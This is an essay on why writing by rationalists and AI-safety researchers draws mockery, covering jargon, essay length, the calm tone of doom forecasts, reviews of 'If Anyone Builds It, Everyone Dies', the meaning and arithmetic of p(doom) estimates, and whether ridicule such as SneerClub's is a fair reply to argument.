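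But the advice also contains the best defence of his length. In one post he argues that a study of whether attitudes cause an outcome must check that the attitudes aren't simply accurate. Few people will follow the principle in that form, so he asks readers to imagine researchers who find that people whose friends think they smoke get more lung cancer, and who conclude that being *seen* as a smoker causes cancer, perhaps through the stress of the stereotype. Readers can see the mistake and then look for it in a harder case. The example is several times longer than the principle, but much clearer. Signposts also help critics by showing them which step to attack.

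The American Conservative's *On Writing Around Censors*, an article prompted by the New York Times's treatment of Alexander, suggests that indirect prose can also be excused because a censorious society makes it risky to write clearly. This might explain some of his mildness on touchy subjects. But the article also warns that writers who have to be evasive on the page find it easier to become evasive in their thinking.

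Friendly readers also complain about the length, but their complaint is more modest than Sandifer's. The Scattered Thoughts blogger admires Alexander and calls his essays carefully constructed, but stopped following him because they took more time than they were worth. When a link to one turns up, the blogger looks forward to reading it but sighs at the hour or two it will take. The jokes about length are therefore accurate, and plain words don't fix the problem, since a plainly worded post can still be far too long. Whether length also hides bad arguments varies by post and can only be judged by reading each one.

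### Calm about the end of the world

Alex Wennerberg (2026) writes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, posted on 11 November, that "there seems to be some serious miscommunication going on." One of his two examples is Evan Hubinger's post agreeing that AI could kill all humans. To Wennerberg, the post reads like a fun fact about the company, like announcing that many of the staff also play the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.

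The other example is a long X post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, responding to a new forecast from the AI Futures Project. The group expects AI to be able to do the work of a researcher at an AI company in 2027. Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, AI systems with the wrong goals would stop you from going about life normally, perhaps because "you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage from something like a major war. Wennerberg thinks Shlegeris made the opposite mistake to Hubinger and buried the threat under dry qualifications. Joe Bernstein, a New York Times reporter, also found it hard to understand someone who thinks the apocalypse is imminent and responds with a long, carefully worded post.

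Wennerberg thinks safety researchers have trained themselves to stay calm so well that they no longer react as other people would, and he doesn't accuse either man of lying. He says he would be out of his mind if he thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance of human extinction next year. He contrasts the researchers with Stop AI, a protest group whose sincerity nobody doubts. Its members have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and its posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

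The best reply to mockery of the calm tone is that people who have to estimate a danger and decide what to do about it will probably do both better if they aren't panicking. Calm also doesn't imply indifference. Passengers want a pilot to announce an engine failure in a flat voice, and they don't conclude that the pilot doesn't care. Some of the qualifications that make posts longer are needed for accuracy. Shlegeris's 20 per cent estimate covered death, enslavement and a badly disrupted life, so a shorter post that gave it as the chance of extinction would have been false.

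But a calm pilot's passengers can also feel the plane turning towards the nearest airport. Wennerberg's sharpest remark about Hubinger is that he came to terms with a possible apocalypse by "making the obvious decision" to become a safety lead at a major AI company. The joke is about what Hubinger did, so he couldn't answer it by sounding more upset.

Some people on Hubinger's side of the argument also dislike the calm tone. The magazine Arc quotes Nate Soares as saying that people in a car heading for a cliff swear and shout at the driver to stop, rather than suggest a talk about "gravity risk".

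Alarm attracts mockery as well. Gizmodo joked that Jacob Coxon's warning should be read beside a campfire, though Coxon had been much less breezy than Hubinger. Wennerberg himself says the Stop AI protesters seem to have been "driven a little bit mad". Frantic people have to prove their sanity, which may be as hard as it is for calm people to prove their sincerity.

Some listeners laugh before a speaker has adopted any particular tone. The audience at a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, laughed at Wennerberg's question about why people worried about extinction and people protesting against data centres have so little to do with each other.

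Wennerberg also suspects that the researchers secretly enjoy the prospect of an apocalypse. He points to the AI Futures Project's preferred future, in which people hold an End of the World party with champagne in 2040, just before a carefully prepared superintelligence takes over. The alternative, in which nobody builds one, gets a few short paragraphs. Readers can check the difference in length, but the secret enjoyment is a guess, and it is hard to rebut because a researcher's denial would seem to confirm that they were hiding it.

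By the three checks, jokes about tone are fair when aimed at Hubinger's exclamation mark but less fair when aimed at Shlegeris, whose key sentence is blunt enough. Put plainly, he was saying there was about a one in five chance that AI would kill you, enslave you or wreck your ordinary life within a year. That wording is just as strange in the middle of a calm post. Soares's complaint shows that a friendly listener can also have trouble with this strangeness, but rewriting the sentence won't help much.

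### One passage written three ways

An invented example makes it easier to see what each version keeps. Here is a passage in the community's style:

> Epistemic status: fairly confident, written quickly. I used to put about 5 per cent on AI agents causing a major disaster by 2030. After reading this month's incident reports I've updated to 15 per cent, though my prior came mostly from vibes. The reports seem like stronger evidence than I'd expected, modulo selection effects. I'd like to hear the strongest counterarguments before I update further.

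"Modulo" comes from mathematics and here means "leaving aside". "Selection effects" are distortions that creep in because some kinds of case are more likely to reach you than others. A parody might go:

> Epistemic status: slightly singed, written quickly. I used to put about 5 per cent on my kitchen burning down tonight. After noticing the flames I've updated to 15 per cent, though my prior came mostly from vibes. The smoke seems like stronger evidence than I'd expected, modulo selection effects. I'd like to hear the strongest case for staying indoors before I update towards the door.

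And this is a plain rewrite of the first version:

> I now think there is about a 15 per cent chance that AI agents will cause a major disaster by 2030. I used to say 5 per cent, which was little more than a guess. This month's reports of agents going wrong were worse than I expected, though nobody reports the days when nothing happens. I'm fairly confident of this, though I wrote it quickly. It frightens me, so please tell me if you see a mistake.

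The parody reproduces the calm tone exactly and changes surprisingly few words, but it unfairly replaces uncertain evidence with conclusive evidence. Anyone who sees flames in a kitchen and raises an estimate only from 5 to 15 per cent is a fool, whereas a month of worrying reports doesn't settle anything about 2030. A reader who knew only the parody would think that rationalists ignore the obvious, but the original writer tripled an estimate on evidence that might be misleading and explained why it might be.

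The rewrite starts with the conclusion, and a stranger can understand all of it. It also drops "I've updated", which suggests a calculation that the writer very likely didn't do. By the odds rule, someone who goes from 5 to 15 per cent is treating the reports as a little over three times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't.

The rewrite has drawbacks too. It is twelve words longer, and it mentions only one of the several distortions that "selection effects" covers, which include journalists' preference for the worst stories. The original writer never mentioned being afraid, so adding "It frightens me" to make a calm person sound sincere misrepresents them.

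A readability formula wouldn't have caught the problem. *Rhetoric for the Good*, a guide to persuasive writing on LessWrong, recommends shorter sentences and a Gunning Fog score between 8 and 13. The score is a rough estimate of how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog score = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The first passage has 65 words in five sentences, and the formula counts eight of the words as long. Its score is 0.4 × (13 + 12.3), or about 10, well within the recommended range. "Prior", "update" and "vibes" count as easy words because they are short. The guide's warning that writers will overestimate how much readers already know is more useful here. It says that text aimed at high-school pupils will end up suiting final-year university students.

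### A popular book with most of the jargon gone

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for people who had never heard of LessWrong. *IABIED and Memetic Engineering*, a friendly post, described the style as noticeably simpler than Yudkowsky's usual one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, also thought the book was mostly better written than their earlier work. If jargon had been the main problem with their writing, reviewers should have found much less to laugh at.

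The alarmed tone of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not stop reviewers from mocking it. Stephen Marche reviewed it with two other books on AI for the New York Times, under the headline "A.I. Bots or Us: Who Will End Humanity First?" (Simanaitis, 2025, *A.I. Primers*). According to the encyclopedia article named after the book, Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being stuck in a room with annoying students on their first mushroom trip. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called parts of it "third-rate sci-fi" and joked that the book hadn't shown that the end was near, though reading it sometimes made the end seem welcome. Another critic, quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), was tired of "parable after parable", main points in bold type and "apocalyptic pomp".

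Reviewers of Yudkowsky's book with Soares brought up his old reputation for wordiness. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, joked that Soares's contribution was to curb his co-author's "logorrhea", a word Sandifer also used to insult Alexander. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* has a friendlier version of the joke, in which Soares does "about half the work" of making Yudkowsky readable.

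The most detailed attack on the prose came from a sympathiser. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* thinks the book should have been a wake-up call and is sorry that it's "such a chore to read". He complains of tortured sentences and smugness. He quotes a parable that opens by asking you to imagine something, "though of course nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable", and a sentence about researchers who "could not make it be true" that an AI would behave in a certain way. He also found the book endless, though it is only 233 pages long.

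Many readers had no trouble with the style of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". In a blurb on Penguin's page for the book, the actor Stephen Fry praises the authors' "brilliant gift for analogy, metaphor and parable", the same devices that wore out the critic in Book Marks. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentioned the complaint about tortured sentences but didn't find them torturous at all.

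Reviewers' opinions of the book's prose didn't always match their opinions of its argument. Transformer's reviewer took the danger seriously but couldn't stand the writing, while the reviewer who liked the writing throughout had a "big disagreement" with the book's main claim. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* opened with a parable to mock the book's habit of starting every chapter with one. When reposting it later, the reviewer reported new evidence that AI models steer by the consequences they expect, and was "updating accordingly", but stood by the verdict on the prose. A handful of reviews can't prove much, but these suggest that the complaints about style didn't come simply from disbelief in the argument.

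Hardly any of the complaints were about rationalist vocabulary. Transformer's reviewer objected that the authors hadn't properly explained "chains-of-thought", the working that an AI model writes out before it answers, or "distillation", which means training one model on the output of another. Both are standard terms in AI research. The jokes were about smugness, parables, repetition, grandeur and the resemblance to a religion. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* opens by comparing the world of AI to "an arcane religion" with priests and worshippers. It does this before mentioning the book, so better sentences in the book wouldn't have prevented the comparison.

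Simplifying also had drawbacks. Clara Collier, who calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligence, writes in *More Was Possible* that the book is more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also much less coherent. Her main example is FOOM, the very fast self-improvement that Egan mocked. She thinks the book's case for near-certain extinction depends on FOOM, but says FOOM gets only two sentences in the introduction and no defence. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't need it. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was also disappointed not to find a detailed explanation of how AI systems work and why experts are worried.

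Yudkowsky and Soares could have dropped the word and kept the argument. They could have written "AI might get much cleverer in a matter of weeks, and here is why we think so", and then explained why in the five pages they gave to nuclear reactors and Chernobyl. Collier advises newcomers who want to know why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die to skip the book and read his old blog posts, even though they are long and "the style can be a turnoff".

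## Why is a stated chance of doom laughed at?

A writer who stops using every term on Han's bingo card can still startle strangers by stating a p(doom), a percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Outsiders laugh at the name and the numbers, and some also have a serious objection.

### From shorthand to record label

For fourteen years after Tim Tyler's 2009 comment on LessWrong, "p(doom)" stayed mostly among rationalists and AI researchers. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public, and journalists picked up the term. That July, Australia's ABC News said in a headline that it had "started as a dark in-joke", and the magazine Fast Company offered to show readers how to calculate their own score. By December the New York Times had called it a "morbid new statistic".

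Sceptics soon began to parody these estimates by giving their own. The software engineer Grady Booch put his p(doom) at about the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into a corner and suffocate him. This is good parody because it keeps the form of a real answer. The event is physically possible, so it has a probability, but one far too small to worry about.

In 2024 the rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard called its new record label p(doom) Records. Asking for a person's p(doom) also became a stock interview question, especially on the podcast *Doom Debates*, where the streamer Destiny raised his to 5 per cent at the end of an episode in February 2026. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) includes a table headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", which runs from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at more than 0 per cent to Yudkowsky at more than 95 per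 cent. Altman's entry is funny as it stands because anyone who isn't certain that AI is harmless could say the same.

### Ten per cent of what?

People who state a chance of doom have been answering different questions, though a list like Shendruk's makes their figures look like rival answers to one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that followed Hubinger's post in September, including those of Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table lists them with two older ones, from Amodei and from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026.

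| Who | Number | What would happen | By when | Assuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | within ten years of building powerful AI | somebody builds it |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | nothing stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | nothing stated |
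| Irving, 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | not stated | somebody builds a superintelligence |
| Williams, 2026 | 70% | human extinction | within three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Christiano's 50 per cent covers much more than death. In the same post he put extinction at about 20 per cent. Williams may be no gloomier than Irving if he expects governments to step in.

When people repeat someone else's estimate, they tend to leave out or change its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute changed Amodei's 25 per cent into a chance of "human extinction" in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In an article about not trusting such figures, Shendruk moves Hubinger's deadline from the next decade to 2030.

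Some of the vagueness was there from the start. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the phrase "grimly funny" and asks which outcomes are similarly bad. There are sensible answers, such as permanent enslavement, but the brackets make the phrase sound like a legal disclaimer. A percentage alone also leaves out the parts of a risk that Benthall identifies: the hazard, the things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are.

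### Gold's objection and Cantrill's prank

Six days after Hubinger's post, Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, asked people at AI companies to stop giving numbers for the chance of doom. He complains that a number implies expertise, so when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting Covid could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that Coxon had spent only three years in research.

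The remark about their careers is the weaker half of the criticism, because Hinton is in his late seventies, has a Nobel prize, and has put his p(doom) at 10 to 20 per cent. But the lack of a track record applies to Hinton as much as to Hubinger. It also applies to the investor Marc Andreessen, who has put his p(doom) at zero, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting that superhuman machines will be harmless.

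Gold also complains that a number implies evidence. He accepts that attaching probabilities to uncertain beliefs can help technical people compare and revise them. But he says these particular probabilities come from "priors and judgment" rather than from data or a model, and that the public can't tell. He goes too far when he says there is no evidence behind Hubinger's figure, since what AI systems can do and how well people can control them surely bear on the danger. But a researcher can't calculate 10 per cent from those observations.

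Gold was following Bryan Cantrill's *The contagion of fear* (2026), which opens with a prank from Cantrill's first year at university. He and some friends burst into a computer lab full of humanities students and shouted that a virus was spreading through their machines. People screamed, yanked out cables and lost their term papers in the week before finals. When the pranksters admitted what they had done, some of the victims wouldn't believe them.

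Cantrill, who now builds computers, concludes that experts must be especially careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to take them on trust. He tells parents that Hubinger's number would give a newborn a greater than one in ten chance of being killed by AI before starting middle school. He also complains that Coxon cited hacked infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would kill everyone.

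The comparison with the prank fails in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus. If he had thought there was a one in ten chance of one, the students would have wanted to know that, and why he thought so. His demand for an explanation is therefore more reasonable than his charge of irresponsibility, and Hubinger could have explained the number without withdrawing it.

### Credence and frequency

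The chance of dying in a plane crash is a frequency, calculated by counting flights and crashes. A credence is how strongly one person believes something, and people can have credences about events that could happen only once, such as whether a sister will marry the man she is seeing. Her family has no past cases to count, but they may still think the marriage more likely than not, and they would be right to think it likelier after she buys a wedding dress.

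Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", which is harsh but quite a good definition of a credence. She contrasts it with the chance of rain, which is also given as a percentage but rests on physics and long records. She also jokes that religions have been predicting the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. This joke proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

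Axios compares Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Passengers would assume that he had test results, whereas an AI researcher may be using the number as shorthand for uncertainty. That explanation isn't very reassuring, since few people would board a plane whose designers put the danger at one in ten because they had no idea how it would fly.

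### What the arithmetic can't supply

Once somebody has a credence, they can do correct sums with it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent over ten years and the same in each year. To get through the decade, humanity has to get through every year of it, so the yearly chance of survival, multiplied by itself ten times, must come to 90 per cent:

yearly chance of catastrophe = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05 per cent

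Over five years the same rate gives a little over 5 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many official risk management frameworks call a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". Hubinger's minimum is about half that, but he was talking about everyone dying, which is worse than most catastrophes. The constant rate is also a simplifying assumption, because if AI keeps improving, the ninth year may be much more dangerous than the first.

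Under Bayes' rule, someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real should raise that to about 18 per cent after seeing evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

The rule doesn't set the starting probability. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on ordinary questions, put it at 0.12 per cent. If both groups saw the evidence from the last paragraph and updated correctly, the worried group would move to 33 per cent and the sceptics to 0.24 per cent, so they would still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. The sceptics would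 need about eight independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach the worried group's starting estimate.

Cantrill quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By that standard, someone who starts at a one in a thousand chance of doom needs evidence about 111 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't before saying 10 per cent, while someone who starts at 5 per cent needs evidence only about twice as likely. Cantrill assumes that extinction by AI is an extraordinary claim and Hubinger evidently doesn't, so the maxim can't settle their dispute.

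People can build an initial estimate of doom from estimates of separate steps. Bengio reached about 20 per cent in 2023 partly by putting a 50 per cent chance on human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance on somebody or something then turning it against humanity. Separating the steps lets a critic say which one looks wrong. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns that the uncertainties may be linked, so multiplying guesses can mislead. He thinks people can analyse a danger that has no historical frequency, but he wants forecasters to reveal their assumptions and say what would change their minds. He adds that giving a precise date can't make up for imprecise evidence.

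### Would words be better?

Gold thinks researchers can warn people without a number. But "possible" and "serious risk" mean very different things to different people. Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, discovered this in 1951, after his office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who read the report took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

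Richards Heuer describes a more systematic test in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Twenty-three NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, such as "highly unlikely", and said what percentage each one conveyed. They agreed about "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others. The group was small, but its members read intelligence reports for a living, so the general public is unlikely to agree more closely.

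AI safety has the same difficulty. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Readers can't tell whether he means 2 per cent or 40. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) cites a study in the medical journal the Lancet, according to which the likelihood of an AI disaster "remains low". Hubinger could use the same phrase, since he thinks a disaster may well not happen.

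A numerical forecast can also be scored. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.36, which is worse. Someone who only called the event "possible" can't be scored or shown to be wrong.

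This defence is weakest for extinction itself. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast, and if humanity is still alive in 2036, Hubinger can say that he always thought this the likelier result. The adversarial collaboration partly addressed this problem by looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change its members' minds about the larger danger. Those forecasts can be checked while there is still time to learn from the results.

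### What happens when you ask more people

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, but the experts put the chance of an "AI-related catastrophe" at only 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that all humans die by 2036 is at least five times the experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2050.

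AI researchers have given higher and far more varied answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". The median was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who say such speculation distracts people from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. That is a reason to ask about those issues too, but it doesn't show that the researchers' answers are too high.

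The answer also depends on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from groups that work on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the researchers' question. People who think AI is harmless seldom attend such events, and the audience's median answer was already between 40 and 60 per cent before the event began.

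Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, whose answers varied much less than the researchers' did. The median was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Cantrill had worried that the sheer number of frightened experts would become "its own kind of evidence". The models are an extreme case of this, because 241 answers based on the same texts provide little more evidence than one.

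Agreement can come from copying, and Shendruk is right that averaging guesses doesn't turn them into measurements. The spread of researchers' estimates shows that the available evidence doesn't lead informed people to a single figure, but that is no reason to choose zero. If ten doctors examine a lump and put the chance of cancer anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent, the patient learns that the doctors don't know, and will probably ask for a biopsy.

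### Laughing at the number and laughing at the risk

Some jokes call p(doom) a guess made to look scientific, which is accurate, and careful users of the term would mostly agree. Others treat it as a fake measurement, which is how many listeners hear it but is unfair to what the speaker meant. Plain words would remove most of this problem. Hubinger could have written, "Nobody can measure this. My own guess is that there's at least a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and here is how I think it could happen." Nobody could mistake that for the output of a model, though Gold would still dislike the "one in ten".

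Stated chances of doom also confuse friendly readers. In a LessWrong post on New Year's Day 2024, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argued that people who exchanged the numbers often hadn't agreed on what counted as doom, by when, or under what conditions. The mockers have therefore found a real failure of communication, which a writer can fix by stating the event, the deadline and the basis for the guess each time.

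Other critics laugh at the danger itself. Gold does not, since he says that AI poses serious risks and that people should raise them in public. Cantrill attacks both the number and the danger, arguing that machines can act in the physical world only as far as people let them, and that robots are nowhere near able to do what the extinction stories need. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says flatly that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligence. If he is right, a 1 per cent chance of doom is almost as silly as a 10 per cent chance, and Hubinger would have to answer him with an argument about what AI systems can do.

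## Is ridicule a fair answer to an argument?

Hubinger could have replied to Gold and Cantrill, who gave reasons for objecting to his 10 per cent. The headline about the New York Jets left him little to reply to, because it contained no reason to think the number was too high or too low. Rationalists who attract many jokes of this kind see them as a way of dodging the argument. Some of the people who make the jokes answer that not every claim deserves an argument.

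### Laughing for company

In a comment about sneer clubs, which the LessWrong Wiki reproduces in full, Yudkowsky theorizes that people who mock in groups are "powerfully reinforced" by landing what feels like a good hit while their friends do the same and congratulate them. They get no such reward for checking whether the target deserved it. He also thinks that when someone talks about science or probability theory, some listeners think the speaker is claiming to be better than them and want to humble the speaker.

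He applies the theory to atheists who meet to sneer at religion, and he agrees with them that God doesn't exist, so a sneer club can be right. He objects that its members would enjoy themselves just as much if they were wrong, so an onlooker learns nothing from their laughter. This is a good point, but it applies to any group that rewards its members for agreeing, including a forum like LessWrong, where readers vote comments up and down. He also guesses that sneerers score highly on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness, which has no bearing on whether their criticisms are correct.

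In *Not the critic who counts*, Aaronson compares SneerClub with RoastMe, a Reddit forum where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. After reading enough of the insults, he realised that nobody is too beautiful or too interesting to roast, and the insults lost much of their power. Similarly, if people would mock a claim just as readily whether it was true or false, the odds rule for updating implies that their mockery leaves the claim's odds unchanged.

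To illustrate how SneerClub treats its targets, Aaronson imagines remarking that it's a nice day and a regular calling him an "entitled nerdbro" for forgetting everyone who can't go outside. His complaint about ridicule therefore includes a parody. Eli Schiff, a commenter who hadn't heard of SneerClub before and mostly disagreed with it, thought Aaronson's whole post could count as a sneer. He also argued that criticism doesn't have to be constructive or useful to the person criticised, and that there is room for sneering just as there is for satire.

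Aaronson's main charge is that SneerClub doesn't engage with the questions behind AI safety. He had expected its regulars to sometimes put the insults aside and ask whether minds vastly smarter than ours are possible, and what such a mind might want. "That never happens," he writes. But it happened at least once, in a thread preserved in *r/SneerClub archives*, where a regular took up these questions, borrowing from Cegłowski's talk. The regular did so only after a visitor who was thinking about a career in AI safety asked politely, and the rest of the thread is mostly jokes.

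In the comments, Aaronson suggests why such exchanges are rare. When an outsider seriously criticises a field, thoughtful people inside it want to discuss the criticism, and the outsider soon becomes a member with some unorthodox opinions. He says this is more or less what happened to him and the rationalists. If he is right, a forum for people who have stayed outside will contain little argument, because the outsiders who like arguing have been talking to the insiders. David Gerard is an obvious exception, since he edited LessWrong's glossary and still ended up a mocker.

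### The skulls on the road

Alexander instead complains that the mockers' criticisms are outdated. Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* starts with an imaginary actor playing an "annoying person" who criticises economists without having read any economics. The actor would say that economists think everybody is perfectly rational and failed to predict the housing crash. Alexander, a psychiatrist, constantly hears that his profession blames everything on people's mothers, a charge he considers about forty years out of date.

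Alexander then writes a speech for a similar critic of rationalists, who says nobody is perfectly rational, people shouldn't try to be Spock from *Star Trek*, and rationality is really a kind of religion. He replies that rationalists have worried about all this from the beginning. Many of them keep public lists of their mistakes, and they tried to get people to say "aspiring rationalists", but the phrase was too long. The skulls in his title stand for earlier movements that tried to remake the world by reason and ended badly. He admits that his community is almost certainly making horrendous mistakes, but he expects them to be new ones. He asks critics to do a quick Google search before accusing it of the old ones.

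The first commenter pointed out that Alexander had attacked what he admitted was a straw man. As the commenter understood him, Will Wilkinson, one of three real critics linked at the top of the post, had instead said that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander answered that he had replied to Wilkinson on Twitter, and that people kept sending him the weaker criticisms, including one with a picture of Spock.

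Another commenter, nelshoy, distinguished between the faults that rationalists discuss and the faults they still commit. Alexander's defence covers only the discussion, so it doesn't answer people who complain that rationalists still commit those faults. For example, LessWrong had a page of jargon in 2009, and fifteen years later Han could still fill a bingo card with jargon.

At least one defender of the community had not noticed that "The Sequences" can sound like scripture to outsiders. In the comments, he called it a completely neutral title, because the posts came in several sequences. The Nybbler replied that "Bible" comes from a word meaning "books". Ilya Shpitser added that "read The Sequences", capital letters and all, "does _not_ pass as neutral language to outsiders". The defender could learn from the joke about scripture how the phrase sounds to strangers, which is hard to find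 out by searching the community's own archives.

### Why not just argue?

SneerClub's regulars don't pretend to be debating. One told a confused newcomer that the forum was for "making fun of internet pseudo-intellectuals", and that anyone curious about effective altruism should probably look elsewhere. Another said "we are jocks who beat up nerds", turning a common rationalist complaint into a boast. Most of the regulars are apparently nerds themselves, and one who had studied computer science disliked Yudkowsky for "butchering" the subject. Aaronson reports that the regulars begged him to stop reading. They were joking for one another and weren't trying to persuade him.

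A newcomer in the archived thread gave a better reason for the forum to exist. They had been sceptical of the rationalists for some time and "increasingly worried I was the only one". Someone who suspects that a confident, well-read group is talking nonsense may need to hear other people laugh before saying so. The laughter doesn't show that the suspicion is correct, and a rationalist surrounded by sceptics could get the same comfort from LessWrong.

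The strongest argument for ridicule comes from a reader who loved Alexander's blog, in comments on Aaronson's post about giving up SneerClub. This reader had spent more than two years arguing calmly with white nationalists in a discussion thread run by the blog's fans. The white nationalists sounded reasonable, agreed that some online feminism went too far, and then recommended states for whites only. They also outnumbered their critics and never ran out of time. "I lost fair and square," the reader wrote, and by then found SneerClub "cathartic". Long debates favour whoever has the most patience, while a joke takes only a few seconds. A calm tone can also make an ugly idea seem respectable.

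Aaronson replied that he had looked through the threads and often found the racist comments calmly rebutted or gently mocked. He also argued that educated people had sneered at Hitler in the 1930s and at Donald Trump more recently, without stopping either. Another commenter observed that it was the Soviet army that stopped Hitler. Neither example settles much about AI safety. Ridicule takes little effort, which helps people who are outnumbered but also makes it easy for a crowd to use against one person who happens to be right.

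Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) together, defend ridicule as a deliberate method. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* presents them as explaining why ridicule works to keep the claims of big technology companies in check. When a company announces a world-changing machine, it benefits whenever people seriously debate how the world will change, because the debate assumes that the machine does what the company says. People can ridicule the announcement without accepting that assumption.

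Bender and Hanna's podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, takes its name from *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television series in which a man and two robots heckle bad films. In an episode about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone, they introduce themselves as seeking "catharsis in this age of AI hype" and popping the worst of it "with the sharpest needles we can find". Catharsis benefits the person laughing, as it did Alexander's disillusioned reader on SneerClub. But Bender and Hanna also promise something more useful, that they "always read the footnotes". Voices of VR, an interview podcast, praises their book's footnotes as well as its playful tone, and Walters (2025) notes in *The ouroboros of hype* that they take machine learning seriously but don't take the technology bosses seriously at all.

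Ridicule with footnotes differs from a sneer because readers can check whether the joke is fair, but it can still be wrong. For example, Bender and Hanna like to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", a phrase that accurately describes their output but suggests that it can't amount to much. By October 2026, the output of such machines had included a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

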